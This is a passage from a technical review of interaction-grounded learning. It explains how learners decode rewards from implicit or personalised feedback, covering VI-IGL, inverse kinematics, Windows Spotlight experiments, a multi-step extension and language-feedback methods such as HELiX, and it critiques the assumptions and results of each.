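1. It takes a batch of recorded rounds and draws a decoded reward for each several times (five in the experiments), using the decoder's current probabilities.
2. For G, it shuffles the feedback among rounds with the same decoded reward. For T, it shuffles the decoded rewards among all rounds.
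3. It adjusts G and T to improve their estimates, and adjusts the decoder to lower the whole objective.

After training, the method fixes the decoder's direction and passes the decoded rewards to an ordinary bandit algorithm, as AI-IGL does. It learns the decoder without using the policy, but training three networks with opposing objectives can be as hard as training a policy and a decoder.

The accompanying theorem shows that, with enough data, the chosen decoder's score on this objective is close to the best possible. It doesn't establish how often the resulting policy will succeed. It also assumes that training finds the optimum, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that for deep networks one of the quantities in the bound can be prohibitively large.

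### How the information method copes with noise

The experiment tested the method on the digit task with 60,000 random rounds, replacing some of the feedback pictures. The replacements were either the letters mentioned earlier, which depend only on the reward, or digits computed from the reward together with the guess, the context, or both. The table gives the accuracy of VI-IGL with β = 10, then that of E2G, the original algorithm, each averaged over 16 runs.

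| What the replacement depends on, besides the reward | 10% replaced | 20% replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 71.0 / 25.0 | 68.8 / 18.5 | 57.8 / 16.8 |
| The guess | 73.6 / 21.6 | 64.1 / 15.1 | 42.8 / 16.4 |
| The context | 72.1 / 15.4 | 62.7 / 21.0 | 51.4 / 24.6 |
| Both | 65.2 / 20.6 | 62.8 / 17.2 | 50.3 / 18.5 |

Without noise, the methods were about equal, at 81.6% for VI-IGL and 82.2% for E2G. With noise, VI-IGL was far ahead in every case. But its results varied widely, with standard deviations between 10 and 24 points.

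Hu and colleagues attribute E2G's failure to noise that makes the feedback after success too similar to the feedback after failure. This explanation is hard to accept at the 10% noise level, where the earlier argument about the letters also applies to the other replacements. When a tenth of the pictures depend on the guess and all ten digits are equally common, the perfect policy scores 0.81 on the original objective with a decoder that accepts only a "1", while a policy that always makes the same guess can score at most 0.08. Training probably failed to find the right policy and decoder. The comparison is good evidence that VI-IGL is easier to train under noise, but weaker evidence that its objective is better.

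The effect of β supports the same conclusion. These experiments used feedback-only decoders, for which β should make no difference if the information is calculated exactly. But without noise, accuracy was 55.7% at β = 0, 81.6% at β = 10 and 72.7% at β = 20. The differences must come from how well the networks estimate the information and how training proceeds. Since the learner has no labels for checking its accuracy, the designers of a real system would have no obvious way to choose β.

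In one further experiment, replacing mutual information with related measures helped against some kinds of noise and hurt against others. In another, giving the decoder the context and action as well as the feedback lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 62.5% without noise, and from 73.6% to 49.6% when a tenth of the pictures depended on the guess.

None of these tests covers feedback that always contains the action, as the brain scans would. VI-IGL's objective also fails in the ten-number task. Under random choice, the feedback carries 3.32 bits about the context and action. A decoder that accepts any five of the ten values captures 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no output can carry, but its outputs carry no information about success. Letting the decoder see the action doesn't solve the problem. The true reward would then score 3.32 − 0.47β and the arbitrary split 2.32 − β. Lower scores are better, so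 the split wins for every β.

Hu and colleagues leave relaxing the assumption of full conditional independence to later work and suggest borrowing from AI-IGL to account for the action. They did not compare their method with AI-IGL, so it is unknown which would do better when only some of the feedback reveals the action.

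## What happens when people signal the same reward in different ways?

Websites that recommend articles learn about their visitors mainly from clicks, and many count a click as success. Maghakian and colleagues cite evidence against this practice. In one study, people reading news online clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. In another, older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, which may reflect their habits more than their enjoyment. *Inferring rewards through interaction*, the team's Microsoft Research article for general readers, adds that older adults click more often on clickbait, so a system that maximises clicks shows them more of it.

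Other reactions are just as ambiguous. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Twenty ignored or swiped past posts on purpose, to change what the platform showed them. One preferred this to the "Not interested" button because she thought too many clicks on it might keep a post from people who needed it. Some people press "like" to steer their recommendations, while others do it simply because they appreciate the post.

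Full conditional independence fails here because the feedback depends on the user, who is part of the context, as well as on the latent reward. Suppose each visitor likes exactly one of ten articles. Half the visitors click only on the article they like, while the other half click only on articles that annoy them, perhaps to leave a complaint.

| Policy | True value | Share of clicks | Best score with one decoder for everybody |
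|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (the reference) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always shows the liked article | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pleases the first half, annoys the second | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Annoys the first half, pleases the second | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The perfect policy gets exactly as many clicks as random choice, so it scores zero with every decoder that uses only the click. The original objective gives a higher score to a policy that serves half the visitors well and the others badly. AI-IGL would not help, because it allows feedback to vary with the action but still assumes that all users react the same way to the same action and outcome.

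### Every user can be reversed separately

Maghakian and colleagues assume instead that the feedback doesn't depend on the action once the context and the latent reward are fixed (P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | x, r)). Different people may react differently, but each person has to react in the same way to everything they like. The researchers acknowledge that real reactions can also depend on the content. Li and colleagues open with a user who skips videos of a kind she enjoys because she wants more variety, so a skip from the same person can mean either dislike or a wish for variety.

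Giving the decoder the context as well as the feedback repairs the original objective, at least on paper. The derivation of the product formula then works for each context separately, and the score is the average over contexts of

(V_x(π) − V_x(π_bad)) × Δ_x

where the subscript x marks the true values and the decoder gap in context x. In the example, a decoder that knows which half a visitor belongs to gives the perfect policy a score of 0.9.

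But every context now has its own reversed solution. With 100 users whose decoders share no parameters, a randomly initialized training run would probably move towards success for about 50 of them and towards failure for the rest. Restarting until all 100 start in the right direction is impractical, because the chance of that is about one in 10³⁰. As with AI-IGL's separate decoders for each action, the corrector would have to check each user's decoder separately.

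AI-IGL has a different problem because it compares real rounds with shuffled ones, which pair one user's context with another's feedback. If users have different habits, the real and shuffled pairs will differ for reasons unrelated to reward. Maghakian and colleagues conclude that the learner has to interpret each round without comparing it with others.

### Working out the action from the reaction

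Their method trains a model to predict which action the learner took, given the context and the feedback. They call this inverse kinematics, a term from robotics for working backwards from a robot's position to the movements that produced it.

Suppose a program picks one of ten labels at random for a picture of a "7". If someone tells you the label was right, you know it was "7". If they tell you it was wrong, you can rule out only "7", which leaves nine labels. You therefore learn much more about which action the program took from a success than from a failure.

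Zhang and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to build the first method for personalised feedback with a proven regret bound. Let f(x, a) be the chance that action a succeeds in context x, and let F(x) be the sum of these chances over all K actions. The learner chooses uniformly at random.

1. The learner picks action a and succeeds with probability f(x, a)/K. It succeeds with any action at all with probability F(x)/K. Dividing the first by the second gives P(a | x, r = 1) = f(x, a)/F(x).
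2. It picks a and fails with probability (1 − f(x, a))/K, and fails overall with probability (K − F(x))/K. So P(a | x, r = 0) = (1 − f(x, a))/(K − F(x)).
3. Under the new assumption, the feedback provides information about the action only through the reward. P(a | x, y) is therefore a mixture of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely success and failure are given the context and the feedback.
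4. Suppose the context and the feedback together always reveal the reward, and write φ(x, y) for the decoder that reads it correctly. One of the two weights is then 1 and the other 0, which gives

P(a | x, y) = φ(x, y) · f(x, a)/F(x) + (1 − φ(x, y)) · (1 − f(x, a))/(K − F(x))

When one of ten actions is correct, F(x) is 1. The formula then gives the action the learner took a probability of 1 if it was correct and 1/9 if it was wrong. The 1/9 is barely more than the 1/10 that action had before the feedback.

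The learner can fit these probabilities by training a classifier, with the context and feedback as input and the recorded action as the label. For each round, the learner then looks up the probability of the action it took and counts a high value as success. On the website, the classifier would learn that a click from a visitor in the first half suggests the article shown was the one that visitor likes, and that a skip from a visitor in the second half suggests the same.

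Leniency no longer helps, because the model has to predict an action that the learner recorded and can't change. If the model treated every reaction as a success, its predictions would get worse, because it would predict the correct action in rounds where the learner took a wrong one.

### What remains of the poor policy

The learner no longer subtracts one policy's score from another's, but it still needs the poor reference policy for data. The first two steps of the derivation require random actions, because if a policy favoured some actions, those actions would be easier to guess whatever the reward. Maghakian and colleagues can also use data from a better policy, with importance weights that make the rounds imitate random choice.

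The learner also needs the information that the reference policy is poor, because this determines which reactions count as success. The table gives the probability of the action taken when some number of the ten actions always succeed and the others always fail.

| Actions that succeed | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
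| 6 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

If more than half the actions succeed, failure is rarer than success and so identifies the action better. A learner that counts high probabilities as success would then pursue failure. The first and last rows are mirrored tasks, and as before, only outside knowledge can tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues state this knowledge as a sparse-reward condition with two parts, both of which must hold in every context:

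- The expected rewards of the K actions add up to at most α, where α < K/2.
- The best action's expected reward is at least θ, where θ > α/(K − α).

Under the first part, random choice succeeds less than half the time. No action can have a probability above 1/(K − α) after a failure. After a success, the best action has a probability of at least θ/α, which the second part ensures is greater than 1/(K − α).

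The best action doesn't have to be reliable. If it succeeds 30% of the time and each of nine other actions succeeds 5% of the time, α can be 0.75 and θ only has to exceed 0.08. The best action's probability is 0.40 after it succeeds and 0.08 after it fails.

Subtraction with a single decoder needed the reference to be poor only on average, but the sparse-reward condition must hold for every visitor. If one visitor likes six of the ten articles on offer, the learner will treat that visitor's annoyance as approval, however hard the other visitors are to please. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 extension to several steps kept a version of the condition that applies to each final state.

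### Indifference as a third reward

Maghakian and colleagues added a third reward value because, in the earlier commercial example, a two-outcome learner sometimes learned to provoke strong dislike. In their model, the reward r is 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. They assume that random recommendations leave people indifferent more than half the time.

This gives a simple test for a strong reaction. After an indifferent one, the probability of the action taken is

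P(r = 0 | x, a) · P(a | x) / P(r = 0 | x)

The numerator is at most P(a | x) and the denominator is more than one half, so the result is less than twice the action's original probability. If the model gives the action more than twice that probability, the user can't have been indifferent. With ten equally likely actions, the cutoff is 0.2.

The test can't distinguish satisfaction from dissatisfaction. The designers must therefore specify one kind of feedback that satisfied users never give and dissatisfied users sometimes do, such as pressing a "dislike" button. The method infers what the other signals mean. A reaction below the cutoff gets a decoded reward of 0. Above the cutoff, a reaction with a dislike gets −1/p and any other gets 1, where p is the share of dissatisfied reactions that include a dislike. The designers have to choose p.

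In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) tested both versions on simulated users who could like, dislike, click, skip or do nothing. The two-reward version alternated between pleasing users and annoying them. The three-reward version soon learned to please them, even though dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time and otherwise skipped. It needed more data when dislikes were rarer.

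The rule has a weakness that didn't show with those users, because they had a fixed opinion of every item. With p = 0.2, a dissatisfied reaction is decoded as −5 a fifth of the time and as 1 otherwise, so its decoded reward averages −0.2 when it should average −1. Suppose an article delights 30% of a group of similar readers and annoys the other 70%. If every strong reaction passes the cutoff, the article's average decoded reward is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16. That is higher than the reward for an article that leaves everyone indifferent, even though the first article's true average is −0.4. Using −9 in place of −5 would correct the error.

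### From simulated readers to Windows Spotlight

In another simulation, Maghakian and colleagues had 100 users respond to a program's choices with one of 100 words. Half the words meant good and half meant bad, but half the users reversed the meanings. The model distinguished the two ways of speaking without any labels. It placed each user and each word at a point on a plane, and both sets of points split cleanly into two groups.

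They also simulated readers of five American news outlets, using posts from the outlets' Facebook pages in 2016. The method took the "angry" reaction as definitely negative. For comparison, two ordinary bandits maximised rewards that Facebook had reportedly favoured, one based on emoji reactions and the other on comments. The emoji reward maximised the dissatisfaction of CBS News and CNN readers, and the comment reward did the same for readers of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*. The personalised method served all five groups about equally well. But the researchers estimated for themselves which posts pleased which readers. They also made the simulated feedback depend only on the reader's outlet and the reward, so the method's main assumption held by design.

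The strongest test used millions of interactions from Windows Spotlight, a Microsoft product that recommends images to hundreds of millions of people. Users could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The table compares both versions with the system already in use, which had a reward function that engineers tuned by hand. A value of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

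| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewards | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
| Two rewards | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |

The two-reward version drew about a third more dislikes. The three-reward version did about as well as the hand-tuned reward, although the interval for dislikes is wide enough to include a substantial increase or decrease. Matching the hand-tuned reward is still useful, because the engineers had built it from about ten times as much historical data.

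Maghakian and colleagues go further in their discussion, saying the method outperformed the hand-tuned reward. A second comparison, on data from other dates, may support this claim. In it, the three-reward version got about 3% more clicks, 7% more likes and 30% fewer dislikes than a bandit trained only on clicks. The table's caption lists that bandit as the baseline, but the bandit's values would be 1 if it were, and they aren't, so the baseline was probably the system in use. If so, the three-reward version got about 8% fewer dislikes than the hand-tuned reward.

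Nobody could observe how satisfied the users were, so the comparison has to treat more clicks as an improvement, even though the method starts from the premise that clicks are unreliable.

### A reward that errs on the low side

The 2022 workshop paper on recommender systems left two theoretical questions open: how the method behaves with limited data, and what happens when the feedback doesn't fully reveal the reward. Zhang and colleagues answered the first question for the case of two rewards.

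The first rule is a hard threshold, which counts a round as a success if the probability of the action taken is at least θ/α. With exact probabilities, this rule never counts a failure as a success, and it can miss successes only for actions other than the best one. In the example with a 30% best action, the threshold is 0.3/0.75 = 0.40, which equals the best action's probability after a success. Any other action has a probability of 0.05/0.75 = 0.07 after a success, so the rule gives it a reward of 0.

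The oversight is harmless because the learner only has to find the best action. For any policy π,

decoded value of π ≤ V(π) ≤ V(π\*) = decoded value of π\*

so no policy can have a higher decoded value than the best one. The trivial reward was a problem because it overrated bad policies. This decoder can't overrate any policy, which leaves nothing for subtraction to correct.

In practice, the learner has only estimates of the probabilities, and a hard threshold is fragile. If the model puts the best action at 0.399 instead of 0.400, its decoded reward drops from 1 to 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the threshold with a ramp. The decoded reward stays at 0 up to the midpoint between 1/(K − α) and θ/α, then rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at θ/α. The width of the ramp is

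σ = ½ × (θ/α − 1/(K − α))

In the example, the ramp runs from 0.25 to 0.40, and an estimate of 0.399 gives a decoded reward of 0.99. The ramp is Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, here 1/σ or about 7. It still never overestimates the true reward, because a failure can't reach the midpoint, and it is still exact for the best action, whose successes reach the top of the ramp.

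A hard threshold at the midpoint would protect the best action nearly as well, since its estimate would have to be wrong by at least σ before the decoded reward changed. The ramp helps more with the other actions. Their probabilities after a success could lie anywhere, including at the midpoint, where a tiny error would switch a hard-threshold reward between 0 and 1.

Neither version handles feedback that leaves the reward uncertain. Suppose one of ten actions is correct, and a user clicks 50% of the time after a success and 20% of the time after a failure. Under random choice, only 22% of clicks follow a success, so the model gives the correct action a probability of 0.22 after a click. With α = 1 and θ = 1, the ramp starts at 0.56, so every reaction gets a decoded reward of 0, and the learner again has a trivial reward, this time one that is always 0. Subtraction works better with such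 noise, because a decoder that outputs 1 for a click has a gap of 0.3 between successes and failures, which is enough to rank policies for this user.

### The cost of learning

Zhang and colleagues built two algorithms that use the ramp. The off-policy algorithm learns only from random actions. It uses N random rounds to fit the model that predicts the action and another N to choose the policy with the highest decoded value, then follows that policy for the remaining rounds.

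The on-policy algorithm also begins with N random rounds to fit the model, but it then keeps learning from its own actions. In each later round, it estimates the decoded reward of every action. An action whose estimate is below the highest by some gap gets a probability of 1/(K + γ × gap), and the action with the highest estimate gets the remaining probability. γ controls how quickly the algorithm abandons actions that look worse. In the digit experiment, it grew as √(Kt), where t is the round. By round 10,000, an action with a gap of 0.5 had a probability of 0.6%.

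Both algorithms have the T^(2/3) regret bound mentioned earlier, for much the same reason as E2G. The on-policy algorithm has no better bound because it needs the same random rounds to fit the model. Its proof also assumes that the learner can represent the average decoded reward of each action.

Both bounds also grow as σ^(−2/3), so the task gets harder as the gap between success and failure narrows. With ten actions, σ is 0.44 if one is correct and 0.04 if four are, so each bound is nearly five times as large with four correct actions as with one.

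### Digits whose meaning depends on the picture

To test the algorithms, Zhang and colleagues changed the digit task to make the feedback depend on the context. The learner sees a digit one higher than the one in the original picture after a correct label and one lower after a wrong label, with 9 and 0 treated as neighbours. An "8" therefore means success if the picture showed a "7" and failure if it showed a "9". If all digits are equally common, perfect labelling and random guessing produce the same mixture of feedback, so the original objective with a feedback-only decoder would again give the perfect policy a score of zero.

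The learner had 60,000 rounds and used small convolutional networks, a standard design for images. The table gives its accuracy on 10,000 new pictures, averaged over four random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Algorithm | Hard threshold | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | 72.6% (1.5) | 75.9% (4.9) |
| On-policy | 89.4% (4.0) | 90.3% (3.7) |

An accuracy of 90% without any rewards is good evidence that inverse kinematics can handle feedback whose meaning changes with the context. The evidence for the ramp is much weaker. With four seeds, its gains of 3.3 and 0.9 points are only about 1.3 and 0.3 standard errors, though Zhang and colleagues describe its advantage as clear. Continuing to learn while acting made a far bigger difference, about 14 points with the ramp.

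The task also gave the ramp little to correct. The exact probability of the action taken is 1 after a success and 0.11 after a failure, and the hard thresholds in the experiment were between 0.33 and 0.65. A hard threshold in that range would misclassify a reaction only if the model's estimates were badly wrong. A task with several correct answers, or with actions that succeed only sometimes, would have been a harder test.

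### Answers judged by simulated users

The second experiment used written feedback. Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and gave the learner five answers to choose from for each. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, a fairly large language model, wrote the good answer, and a version about one sixtieth the size wrote the four bad ones. The larger model also simulated the user by writing a reply based on the question, one of the answers and an instruction to be satisfied or dissatisfied.

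The learner was the on-policy algorithm, built on another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It used 10,000 questions to learn which answers went with which reactions and the other 10,000 to learn which answers to choose. Zhang and colleagues report that it learned effectively and that the decoded reward stayed below the true one, as the theory predicts. They plot these results as curves but give no final accuracy.

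The experiment's settings fall outside the theory because α was K/2 = 2.5, and the sparse-reward condition requires α to be less than K/2. With θ = 1, θ/α and 1/(K − α) are both 0.4, so the formula for σ gives a ramp of zero width. The experiment used σ = 0.1 instead, which puts the ramp between 0.3 and 0.4. Because only one answer in five was good, the exact probability of the chosen answer is 1 after a success and 0.25 after a failure, so this ramp still separates the two. But an estimate slightly above 0.3 would give a failure some reward. Setting α to 1 would have satisfied the condition and started the ramp at about 0.63.

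The simulated feedback may also have broken the assumption about the action. The model playing the user was given the answer, so a dissatisfied comment could mention something that appeared in only one of the four bad answers. The comment would then identify the answer despite the failure, and the learner would count it as a success. This can't have happened very often, since the decoded reward stayed below the true one on average. Llama was also pretrained on a great deal of text and had presumably learned how satisfied people write, so the learner did not have to discover the meaning of the feedback from nothing, which it does have to do with brain signals.

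Real users' reactions would be harder to interpret than the simulated ones in this test. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 human participants, and reports that the models were too cooperative, too alike in style and more positive in their feedback. The similarity in style matters most here, because testing a method for personalised feedback requires users who express themselves differently, and a single model wrote all the reactions in this test.

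Simulated users can also push back for different reasons than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies to the same chatbot conversations. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of the messages that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. For one GPT-based simulator, both figures were 27.1%. This simulator objected mainly when the chatbot's position was wrong, even if the chatbot agreed with the simulated user. Other simulators came closer to real users, so Huang recommends checking each one.

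Feedback from real conversations has so far given mixed results, even with methods that don't have to discover what the feedback means. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied whether a language model improves more if it learns from what users said as well as from whether their feedback was positive or negative. Learning from what users said helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones.

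## Does the approach extend to decisions made over several steps?

The methods so far assume that each action gets its own feedback. But a booking assistant asks what the customer wants, reads the reply and books a table before the customer shows whether the result was right. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended inverse kinematics (predicting the action from the context and the feedback) to such problems.

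The extension uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions over several steps. An episode, such as one conversation, has H steps. At each step the learner takes an action, and the next state depends on the current state, that action and chance. The context stays fixed throughout. The latent reward depends only on the context, the final state and the final action, and the learner receives one piece of feedback at the end. Given the context, the final state and the reward, that feedback must carry no further information about the actions.

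### Getting to where the feedback is informative

Inverse kinematics needs random actions, but random actions over several steps often fail to reach useful states. In the simulated task that Zhang and colleagues built, the learner starts in a good state and has five actions. The first action keeps it in a good state 90% of the time, and each of the others does so only 10% of the time. The learner cannot leave a bad state, and every final action taken there fails. A random action keeps the learner in a good state 26% of the time, so only about 7% of episodes are still in a good state after two moves, and about one in 700,000 would be after ten. Always choosing the first action keeps 81% of episodes in a good state after two moves and 35% after ten.

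The algorithm therefore learns to travel first and experiments only on arrival.

1. For each final state, the learner gets an artificial reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise. It can see which state it is in, so it can observe this reward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm finds a "homing policy" for that state.
2. It measures how often each homing policy reaches its target and drops the states with a share below 4ε, where ε is a small number that the designers choose. With high probability, no policy could reach a dropped state in more than 6ε of episodes, so ignoring it costs little.
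3. It travels to each remaining state, takes a random action there and records the context, action and feedback. After N₀ such records, it fits an inverse-kinematics model for that state.
4. It converts the model's probabilities into a decoded reward, using the ramp from the single-step method and an extra check described below.
5. In the remaining episodes, it estimates the decoded reward of each final action and, from simple counts, where each action leads. It follows the policy that looks best on these estimates, with an added term that stops it from abandoning any action too early.

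Step 3 still uses the random reference policy, but only for the last action. The learner needs a competent policy for the earlier actions.

### When every action earns the same

Zhang and colleagues assume that, for a given context, every final state is either heterogeneous or homogeneous. A heterogeneous state meets the sparse-reward condition from the single-step method, which means the actions' expected rewards add up to at most α (below K/2) and the largest is at least θ. In a homogeneous state, all actions have the same expected reward, c.

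The good final state in the simulation is heterogeneous, because the first action succeeds 90% of the time there and the other four succeed 10% of the time. Before the feedback, each action has a probability of 0.20. After a success, the first action's probability is 0.9/1.3 = 0.69, and after a failure it is 0.1/3.7 = 0.03. In a homogeneous state, where all K actions succeed with the same probability c, the same formula gives c/(Kc) = 1/K after a success and (1 − c)/(K − Kc) = 1/K after a failure, so the feedback doesn't change any action's probability.

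The extra check in step 4 uses this difference. The smallest deviation from 1/K that a heterogeneous state can produce is

κ = (Kθ − α) / (K(K − α))

In the simulation, κ is about 0.17. If every probability is within κ/2 of 1/K, the decoded reward is c. If at least one probability is κ or more away from 1/K, the ramp gives the reward. In between, the estimator blends the two so that a small error in the model can't cause a jump in the reward.

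The designers have to know c beforehand, because the records can show that a state is homogeneous but not what c is. The probabilities are flat whether everything in the state pleases the user or everything annoys them. Subtraction would not help either, because every policy does exactly as well as random choice in that state.

Suppose a booking assistant can either ask a useful question or apologise and give up. After the question, the best of five bookings satisfies the customer 80% of the time. After the apology, 10% of customers are satisfied whatever the assistant does.

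| c entered by the designers | Decoded value of asking | Decoded value of apologising | What the learner does | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.8 | 0.1 | Asks | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Asks | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Apologises | 0.1 |

The last row shows the trivial reward again, but in only one state. The middle row shows that a moderate error is harmless, because only the order of the two values matters. An error in the other direction can also do damage. If the assistant could hand customers over to a human colleague who satisfies 95% of them whatever the assistant does next, a c of 0 would stop it from ever handing them over.

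All homogeneous states also share one value of c. If an assistant could either apologise or call a colleague, both options would therefore have the same decoded value, which would give no basis for choosing the call.

Zhang and colleagues argue that homogeneous states are usually failures, such as a generic "I don't know", to which designers can assign 0. That seems reasonable for failures. But designers need to know c partly because the approach allows a user to express satisfaction differently in every final state. If they could assume that each user reacts to success in the same way everywhere, a decoder fitted in a heterogeneous state could also be used in a homogeneous one, and the learner could estimate c. This would have been possible in the simulation, where the meaning of the feedback depends only on the context.

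Some states are of neither kind. For example, if three of the five bookings would please the customer, the rewards add up to more than K/2 but still differ between actions, so the theory does not apply.

### Why regret grows as T^(3/4)

The main theorem bounds the regret over T episodes by a term that grows as T^(3/4), plus a smaller term from estimating the rewards. Zhang and colleagues had proved a bound that grows as T^(2/3) for the single-step case. Halving the bound on average regret per episode takes 16 times as many episodes in the multi-step case, compared with 8 times as many in the single-step case.

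Three costs explain the exponent. If only T, N₀ and ε vary, they are roughly as follows.

- Collecting N₀ records in a state that the learner reaches in a share ε of episodes takes N₀/ε episodes.
- Ignoring the dropped states costs up to Tε.
- Errors in the fitted decoder cost T/√N₀.

Setting N₀ = √T and ε = T^(−1/4) makes all three equal to T^(3/4). For a million episodes, that means 1,000 records per state and an ε of about 0.03. In a single-step problem, each record takes only one round, so the trade-off is the same as in E2G.

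Zhang and colleagues attribute the slower rate to both the homing policies and the collection of records. By their own breakdown, however, it comes from the collection, since learning the homing policies takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², which is only √T here. If every final state were easy to reach, ε would not have to shrink as T grows, and the same calculation would again give T^(2/3). They leave open what the best possible rate is.

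The bound also grows with the number of states, actions and steps, and with how steeply the decoded reward can change. For the small simulated task, these factors raise it to about 65,000 over 40,000 episodes, even without the constants and logarithms. Regret can't exceed one success per episode, or 40,000 in total, so this theorem, like the one for E2G, guarantees nothing at the scale of the experiment.

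### A simulation and some bookings

The simulated task has three steps, five states and two contexts. The feedback equals the reward in the first context, which occurs 70% of the time, and is reversed in the second. The best policy always takes the first action and earns 0.9³ = 0.729, while random choice earns about 0.02. Over 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the learner's average reward approached 0.7, and its decoded reward stayed slightly below the true one, as the theory predicts.

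The 40,000 episodes don't include the earlier stages. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 episodes to learn each of two homing policies and then collected 5,000 records in each final state. Even with the best possible homing policies, these stages take about 21,000 more episodes.

The task is also an easy test of personal feedback, because the best policy is the same in both contexts. A learner that ignored the context and counted every 1 as a success would also learn that policy, since the feedback usually has its ordinary meaning.

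The second experiment used about 3,700 restaurant and cinema bookings from two existing dialogue collections. The assistant first chose one of three clarifying questions and then one of five bookings. The right question and booking came from the collections. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, wrote the wrong options and the customer's answers and final comments. The average reward rose to 0.95 out of a possible 1. A booking chosen at random would be right one time in five.

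This result is weak evidence about the new algorithm, because the experiment left out the homing policies. The state is the whole conversation so far, and almost every conversation is different, so the learner can't practise returning to the same state. Instead, it chose actions at random for the first 500 requests, fitted a single inverse-kinematics model and learned its policy on the other 3,200. Random choice works in a dialogue with only 15 combinations of question and booking, because it picks the useful question a third of the time, but it would not work in a long dialogue.

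The feedback was also simpler than the theory allows. The printed instructions for the customer's final comment specify whether the customer is satisfied, but include neither the request nor the booking. All customers therefore shared the same two sets of comments, satisfied and dissatisfied, and one decoder would have been enough for all of them. As in the earlier chatbot experiment, the pretrained models could presumably recognise a complaint from the start. A wrong booking differed from the right one in a single detail, which they may be able to detect without feedback.

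### What stands between this and live use

Several of the theory's assumptions are hard to reconcile with real conversations. The theory requires a finite set of states that the learner can visit repeatedly. It also requires that the context not affect where an action leads. The booking task already violates this requirement, because the context is the customer's request, which affects how the customer answers questions. The model also cannot use feedback that arrives before the end, such as a customer's irritation halfway through a conversation. Zhang and colleagues name context-dependent transitions and earlier feedback as future work.

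The assumption that feedback always reveals the reward is just as strong, since many satisfied users do nothing. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a 2026 paper on learning from actions such as copying an answer, treats a copy as the result of both liking the answer and bothering to act. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore have disliked it, or liked it and not acted.

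Over several steps, this ambiguity can send the learner to the wrong state. Suppose an assistant can give a short answer that is always right or a long report that is right 60% of the time. Users copy 90% of the right reports but only 40% of the right short answers, which they can just read. If c is 0 and only one final action can succeed in each state, the decoder counts only the copies. The short answer then gets a decoded value of 0.40 and the report 0.54, so the learner writes reports. A missed success lowers the estimate for the actions in one context in a single-step problem, but here it also distorts the comparison between final states, even if the best action within each is clear.

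### Feedback that the learner can already understand

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study a learner that already understands the language of its feedback, so it need not discover what the words mean. The learner considers many hypotheses, each a text that describes the task fully enough to determine the reward of every action. A "hypothesis verifier", in practice a language model, judges whether each hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. Their algorithm, HELiX, discards the inconsistent ones. If some action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them.

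Words can also convey more information than a reward. Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options each. By Xu and colleagues' measure, the difficulty of learning is on the order of 10⁵ if the feedback is only whether the whole solution is right, about 50 if it identifies the first wrong step, and about 5 if it also gives the correction. A method that decodes every reaction into a single number discards this extra information.

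HELiX also has a regret bound of order T^(3/4), but the matching exponent is a coincidence. HELiX's exponent comes from assuming very little about the verifier's scores, and the bound improves to order √T if those scores are squared errors. The HELiX theory covers repeated single decisions, not problems in which the state depends on earlier actions.

This requires a verifier that is right on average and a known rule for turning each hypothesis into rewards. If the verifier's average error is Δ, the regret bound gains a term proportional to √Δ in every round, so the guaranteed average regret no longer shrinks to zero. Xu and colleagues present interaction-grounded learning as a special case in which the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses with different rewards. The mirrored tasks described earlier fail that condition because their data are identical and their rewards are opposite. Someone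 still has to exclude one of the tasks, and nobody has a verifier for unlabelled brain signals that could determine which one.

Later work relaxes some of this dependence. A user who rejects a film might say "I wanted something from the 90s", and a program that misreads such a remark could rule out every good answer. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that treats each requirement it extracts from feedback as a proposal. TRACE suggests several items that meet the proposed requirement and adopts the requirement only if no reply contradicts it. On a film-recommendation task with a limit of 20 suggestions, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for methods that put the feedback into the prompt. The program can therefore recover from misreading what the user wants, but it still needs a reliable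 way to detect contradictions.

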